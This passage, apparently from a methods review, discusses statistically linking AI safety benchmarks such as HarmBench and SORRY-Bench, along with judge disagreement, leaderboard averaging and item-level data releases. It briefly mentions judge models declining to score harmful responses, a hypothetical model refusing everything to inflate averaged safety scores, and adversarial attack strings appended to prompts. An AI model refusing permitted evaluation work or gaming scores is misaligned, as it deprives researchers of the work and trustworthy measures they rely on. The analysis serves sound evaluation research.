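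Two judges ranked the two Llama models in opposite orders when Wan and colleagues compared them. HarmBench's classifier gave an attack success rate of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, whereas OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A constant λ could not account for this, because it can never reverse the order of two models on the same prompts. However, the gap from HarmBench's classifier was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 hand-labelled successes, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that were not hand-labelled as successes, and string matching identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

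In the hate speech study, language models also differed from human raters more on some questions than on others. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a separate severity adjustment for each combination of model and question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. The models were more likely to apply the general label "hate speech" than their overall severity predicted, but generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Such adjustments help find the problem, but if every judge has its own adjustment for every prompt, the statistical model can fit any disagreement and no longer links the judges to a common scale.

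The gap between a judge's scores and those of human experts can also depend on how harmful a response is. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored samples from two tests. The judge understated the danger most in the worst cases in the test of models' defences, but in the test of harmful responses it came closest to the experts on the worst ones. Subtracting a constant would therefore not correct the scores in either test.

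Random errors don't shift all scores equally either. A judge that gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random turns a true pass rate of 95% into 86% but leaves a rate of 50% unchanged. An analyst can partly allow for this by giving each judge a discrimination parameter as well as a severity parameter.

If researchers have saved the responses, they can score both benchmarks with one judge and won't need severity terms. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to score ten safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, AdvBench and XSTest, though not all with the same instructions. But a single judge still applies its own definition of harm. If it often labels fake news as harmless, a benchmark with many misinformation requests will look easier than it is, and the link will pass this error on to the converted scores. Researchers could measure the error by hand-labelling a sample of responses on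 each topic before calculating A and B.

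## Which safety benchmarks could be linked now, and is linking worth doing?

Once the same judge has scored both benchmarks, an analyst can calculate a conversion between them, but the conversion is useful only if a model's score on one benchmark predicts its score on the other well. For the SAT and ACT, Dorans checked this using only the correlation between the two scores.

### How high must the correlation be?

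Suppose we have to guess a model's SORRY-Bench score and know nothing about the model. The best guess is the average, and our uncertainty is the standard deviation of all the scores. If we then learn the model's HarmBench score, a regression line gives a better guess. Its errors have a standard deviation √(1 − ρ²) times as large, where ρ is now the correlation between the two benchmarks. Dorans therefore measures the reduction in uncertainty as

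1 − √(1 − ρ²)

and recommends a concordance only if this is about 50% or more, which requires a correlation of at least 0.866. The requirement is stricter than it may sound, since a correlation of 0.5 reduces uncertainty by only 13%. Dorans admits that any cut-off is arbitrary. For comparison, he notes that a test with a reliability of 0.75 also has a standard error half as large as the standard deviation of its scores.

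The formula describes regression, however, and a concordance makes larger errors because it keeps the full spread of the scores. Moses (2014), in *Quantifying Error and Uncertainty Reductions in Scaling Functions*, derives the equivalent for a linear concordance:

1 − √(2(1 − ρ))

This falls to zero at a correlation of 0.5 and is negative below that, meaning the converted score is a worse guess than the average. The table applies both formulas to the SAT and ACT and to the trait correlations from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

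| Pair | Correlation | Reduction with regression | Reduction with a concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT and ACT overall scores | 0.92 | 61% | 60% |
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 54% | 53% |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 19% | 8% |
| TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 | 15% | 2% |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and TruthfulQA | −0.56 | 17% | −77% |
| SORRY-Bench or HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard | −0.67 to −0.77 | 26% to 36% | −83% to −88% |

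Only HarmBench and SORRY-Bench pass. Even for them, a converted score is a rough estimate. If SORRY-Bench scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the typical error of a converted score is 7 points, so a 95% interval extends about 14 points in each direction. Converted scores can therefore distinguish a strict model from a lax one, but they can't reliably rank two models that are close together.

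### The same pair in another panel

The correlation of 0.89 comes from 134 models. If the models were independent, its 95% confidence interval would be 0.85 to 0.92, which corresponds to a reduction in uncertainty of between 47% and 61%. But many of the models are related. If they provided only as much information as 60 independent models, the interval for the correlation would widen to 0.82 to 0.93. The pair probably passes Dorans's test, but the data are not sufficient to be sure.

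The choice of models can change the correlation much more than chance does. Dorans points out that among students who score 750 or above on SAT mathematics, even two editions of the same test would correlate poorly, because the students are so similar. The models in the panel for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench varied widely, from about 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Suppose a regulator is interested only in the leading models, and their HarmBench scores are half as spread out. If the regression line and the size of its errors in percentage points stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.70 and the reduction in uncertainty to 28%, because the errors are larger relative to the differences between models.

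A mixed panel can also make a link look better than it is. If half the models have had safety training and half have not, the gap between the two groups can produce a high correlation even if the benchmarks are unrelated within each group. An analyst should therefore recalculate the correlation using only the kind of model whose scores people will convert. Rescoring both benchmarks with one judge could also raise or lower the correlation.

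### What each pair could support

A concordance requires both a high correlation and similar content. The table gives the strongest link that current evidence supports for each of four kinds of benchmark pair.

| Pair | Strongest link | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of harmful requests, such as HarmBench (without copyright requests) and SORRY-Bench | Concordance for a stated panel | Similar content and a correlation of 0.89, but different topics and scoring rules rule out equating |
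| Refusal and over-refusal, such as HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard | Prediction | A strong negative correlation helps a regression but makes a concordance misleading |
| Refusal and toxicity of generated text, such as HarmBench and RealToxicityPrompts | None yet; at most a weak prediction | One gives the model a request and the other a text to continue, and the likely correlation is low |
| Refusal and hazardous knowledge, such as HarmBench and WMDP | Weak prediction | One tests what a model is willing to do and the other what it knows |

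No study described so far gives a correlation between HarmBench and RealToxicityPrompts. The nearest evidence is Ai2's analysis of general reasoning and safety, which included ToxiGen, a test of toxic language. If reasoning and safety are uncorrelated and nothing else connects the benchmarks, HarmBench and ToxiGen should correlate at about 0.42. At that correlation, regression would reduce uncertainty by 9%, while a concordance would increase it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) also reports that RealToxicityPrompts could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT by 2023, although researchers kept using it.

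The same calculation gives a correlation of about −0.47 between HarmBench and WMDP. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to answer more biology questions correctly, which lowers their WMDP safety scores. A concordance would match the highest refusal rates with the lowest biology accuracy, roughly the opposite of the real pattern.

Not every pair of harmful-request benchmarks will pass. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on HarmBench and on a version that adds a string of characters designed to get past a model's defences, which lowered scores by 26% on average. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.86, just below Dorans's cut-off, but with only nine models the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 0.97. Prompts with and without attacks may therefore need separate scales.

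Even two results labelled "HarmBench" may need linking. Mazeika and colleagues applied 16 attack methods to the benchmark's requests and judged the responses with their own classifier, whereas the HELM Safety leaderboard uses the requests without attacks and relies on different judges.

### A study of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench

The first step would be to define the trait narrowly enough to decide which prompts belong. For example, defining it as "refusing direct requests for seriously harmful content" would exclude HarmBench's copyright requests and probably SORRY-Bench's requests for legal advice. The analyst should choose the prompts before looking at any results. Otherwise, they could easily drop whichever prompts lower the correlation and make the link look much better than it is.

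Every model in the panel would then answer both sets of prompts with the same system prompt, sampling settings, length limit and number of attempts. With 60 models and at most 740 prompts, that is up to 44,400 responses. To save work, a first version could reuse the responses that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* has already collected for both benchmarks under one protocol. A single judge would then need to give about 124,000 new verdicts for the 169 models with complete responses.

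The judge must also be a model that doesn't refuse to score harmful text. Kaiyom and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a usable verdict on only 73% of one weak model's HarmBench responses, whereas GPT-4o judged them all. Claude failed mainly on the more harmful responses, so excluding the ones it failed to judge would make the least safe models look safer. If the judge must change during the study, both judges should score a common set of responses. Moses describes this remedy for essay tests, where it is called trend scoring.

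Before calculating a link, the analyst would check whether a statistical model with a single trait for all the prompts predicts held-out responses almost as well as one with a separate trait for each benchmark. If it does much worse, the analyst should report a prediction instead of a concordance. The analyst would also test each prompt for differential item functioning between AI model families, read the prompts that fail, and calculate the link with and without them.

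With so few models, a simple method such as linear linking or the Rasch model is best. The error in the conversion and the error for an individual model need separate estimates. For a linear link based on 60 independent models, with the same correlation of 0.89 and standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the conversion is about 0.9 points for an average model and 2 points for a model two standard deviations from the average. The typical error for an individual model is still 7 points. Adding models to the panel reduces the conversion error but not the error for an individual model, which comes from real differences between the benchmarks and from chance in each model's scores.

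Next, the analyst would calculate the link separately for each large model family and for older and newer models, and report how far the results differ. The most demanding check is to run models released after the link is calculated on both benchmarks and see whether their SORRY-Bench scores fall within the predicted intervals as often as they should. A link that fails this check isn't worth publishing, because most people will use the table for new models.

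The published table should give both errors for every converted score, along with the panel, the judge's version, the test settings, the date and the range of scores covered. It should also come with advice like that in College Board's *SAT and ACT Comparison*. Users should read a matched score as the same rank within a group that took both tests at about the same time, and should not convert averages. For example, suppose a curved conversion turns 60 into 40, 80 into 75 and 100 into 90. The average of 60 and 100 is 80, which converts to 75, but the average of their converted scores is 65.

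Such a table would also go out of date. Stanford AIMS's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of its textbook on AI measurement, lists problems that researchers have barely begun to address, including items whose difficulty changes and benchmarks that stop separating models. Testing a few new models on both benchmarks every few months would show when the table needs replacing.

### Why not give every model every test?

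The strongest objection to linking safety benchmarks is that running a language model on another few hundred prompts is usually cheap. Moses recounts that some early proposals for a concordance between the SAT and ACT aimed to spare pupils excessive testing, a reason that doesn't apply to language models.

If a model passes 80% of SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts, its score has a standard error of about 2 points, assuming the prompts are independent. A score converted from HarmBench has a typical error of 7 points, and about 33 randomly chosen SORRY-Bench prompts would be as precise. Adaptive testing, which picks each prompt based on the previous answers, needs even fewer. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, about ten adaptively chosen prompts from one benchmark produced a ranking that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full benchmark's ranking. Ten adaptively chosen SORRY-Bench prompts may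 therefore predict a model's SORRY-Bench score better than all of HarmBench does.

Linking is more useful when nobody can run the model any more. If a developer has withdrawn a closed model and only its HarmBench score is available, a link is the only way to estimate how it would have done on SORRY-Bench. The panel would need open-weight models from the same period, because a link based on current models might not hold for older ones. This makes linking worthwhile for measuring how much safety has improved over several years.

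Private benchmarks are a weaker reason for linking. Outsiders can't run the hidden prompts, so a link from a public benchmark could let them estimate a model's score. But the benchmark's owner can test any available model directly, which would be more accurate. The link would also fail if developers trained on the public prompts.

Linking would save the most money on tests that need human graders or that involve agents using tools over many steps, because these cost far more to run than refusal tests. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, estimate that repeating all the evaluation runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the database holds more than 200,000 results, and running a few hundred refusal prompts on one model would cost a tiny fraction of that total. The correlations in this section come from single-prompt tests, so they provide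 no basis for linking the more expensive ones.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that one model's service gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items after two months, while random variation would explain changes on about 2%. Testing such a model today would not show how it behaved when its developer published the original score. Linking can't recover the old behaviour either, but it can start from the old score. Linking is more clearly useful when the benchmark itself changes, because the maintainers can run the same models on both versions before retiring the old one.

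Some scores are available only from developers, particularly for models that the public can't yet use. Linking could help compare these scores, but only if the developers describe how they ran the test. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the results in their database lacked information about the service or software that ran the model. They also cite two published scores for the same LLaMA model on the knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because the testers used different evaluation software. If developers leave out these details when they report safety scores, linking can't show whether a low score reflects an unsafe model or an unusual test setup.

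For current models that anyone can query, running the missing benchmark is better than linking. Linking is mainly useful for historical comparisons and for replacing old benchmarks with new ones.

### Averages, grades and separate scores

Leaderboards already combine or compare safety results without linking them. HELM Safety reports the unweighted average of scores on five benchmarks: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team, XSTest and BBQ. The BBQ score is the share of correct answers. For the other four, two language models score each response and the leaderboard averages their scores. The table shows results that the Future of Life Institute (2025) took from the leaderboard in November 2025.

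| Model | HarmBench | Range on the other four | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.84 |

The five benchmarks have equal weight in the average, but HarmBench almost entirely determines the models' order because they hardly differ on the other four. The average also obscures low individual scores. Grok-4 averaged 0.84 despite scoring only 0.40 on one of the five.

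Averaging can reward excessive caution too. A model that refused every prompt except BBQ's multiple-choice questions would be useless, but it could still get a high average. Suppose it matched GPT-5's 0.97 on BBQ, and refusing counted as right for all the harmful prompts and wrong for XSTest's 250 safe ones. It would then score 0.44 on XSTest and 1.00 on the other three benchmarks, for an average of 0.88, which is higher than DeepSeek R1's or Grok-4's.

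AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, compares each system with a reference built from small open-weight models. A system is Excellent if fewer than 0.1% of its responses are unsafe. Otherwise, it is Very Good if it gives fewer than half as many unsafe responses as the reference, Good if it gives up to 1.5 times as many, Fair up to 3 times, and Poor above that.

Comparing systems with a reference corrects for some differences in difficulty, since harder prompts also raise the reference's failure rate. The reference serves as the single shared model in a common-model design. The correction is approximate because the grades use ratios of failure rates. Suppose a system's odds of giving an unsafe response are always twice the reference's. If the reference fails 5% of the prompts, the system fails 9.5%, or 1.9 times as many, and its grade is Fair. On a harder set where the reference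 fails 40%, the system fails 57%, or 1.4 times as many, and its grade is Good. Ratios of odds would avoid this problem if all prompts had the same discrimination. Grades also depend on the choice of reference, so replacing it with a safer one would lower other systems' grades even if those systems had not changed.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* recommends reporting distinct traits separately and justifying the weights in any average. A profile might give separate scores for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, toxicity and hazardous knowledge. It can't produce a single ranking, but a model that refuses everything would no longer look both safe and useful. Linking could also fill gaps in a profile. An old HarmBench result could be converted to supply a missing refusal score, with a wide interval to show that it is an estimate, but the other scores would need their own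 tests.

### What item-level data would make possible

Many published results contain only overall scores, which limits what an analyst can check. The table shows how much more detailed releases would add.

| Data released | What an analyst could do |
|---|---|
| Overall scores for the same models on two benchmarks | Calculate a correlation, a prediction or a concordance |
| The verdict on every prompt | Also estimate difficulties, test for several traits and differential item functioning, and leave out unsuitable prompts |
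| The text of prompts and responses | Also rescore both benchmarks with one judge and check individual verdicts |

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that researchers should publish item-level data with their results by default, wherever law and ethics allow. Its repository, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. It stores the original prompt separately from the version the model received, so an analyst can see whether two research groups used the same wording. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models, and many of those at the lower end have too few models for a reliable link.

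Every Eval Ever has a broader collection of mostly overall scores, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with a standard format for optional item-level results. The format records whether a developer or an outside group ran the test, which settings are unknown, and whether a lower score is better. The last field would prevent the serious mistake of reading safety scores in the wrong direction, since 0% is the best result on SORRY-Bench and the worst on some other benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues also used the format to compare official HELM results with their own reruns. On one benchmark, the two runs used different examples despite having the same instructions, which overall scores alone would not have shown.

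Item-level data can also expose faulty prompts. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for items on which more capable models were less likely to match the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had the wrong label, judging by reference labels from GPT-5.4. Some errors had passed unchanged from one benchmark into another. Such copied errors are a particular risk for anchor items, because a prompt with the same wrong label in two benchmarks gives consistent results in both and can pass a test for differential item functioning. Land and Bikel's method suits questions with a correct answer better than refusal prompts, since there is no general reason to expect more capable models to be stricter.

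Publishing everything would sometimes be unsafe, because answers that comply with harmful requests may contain dangerous instructions. Researchers could release the verdicts openly, identifying each prompt by a code, and give the text only to people they have vetted. The same approach would suit private benchmarks. Outsiders could then check the correlation and the link, though they would have to trust the owner about the content of the prompts.

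Some of the data needed for linking already exists in Stanford AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, which holds 92.1 million item-level responses to 270 benchmarks. It includes HELM Safety results for 81 models on HarmBench, Röttger and colleagues' XSTest, and two other sets of harmful requests, *Anthropic Red Team* and *SimpleSafetyTests*. An analyst could use these results to compare refusal with over-refusal across the same models, scored by the same judges. But Stanford AIMS marks all four benchmarks as saturated, so linking any of them would be least informative about the safest models.
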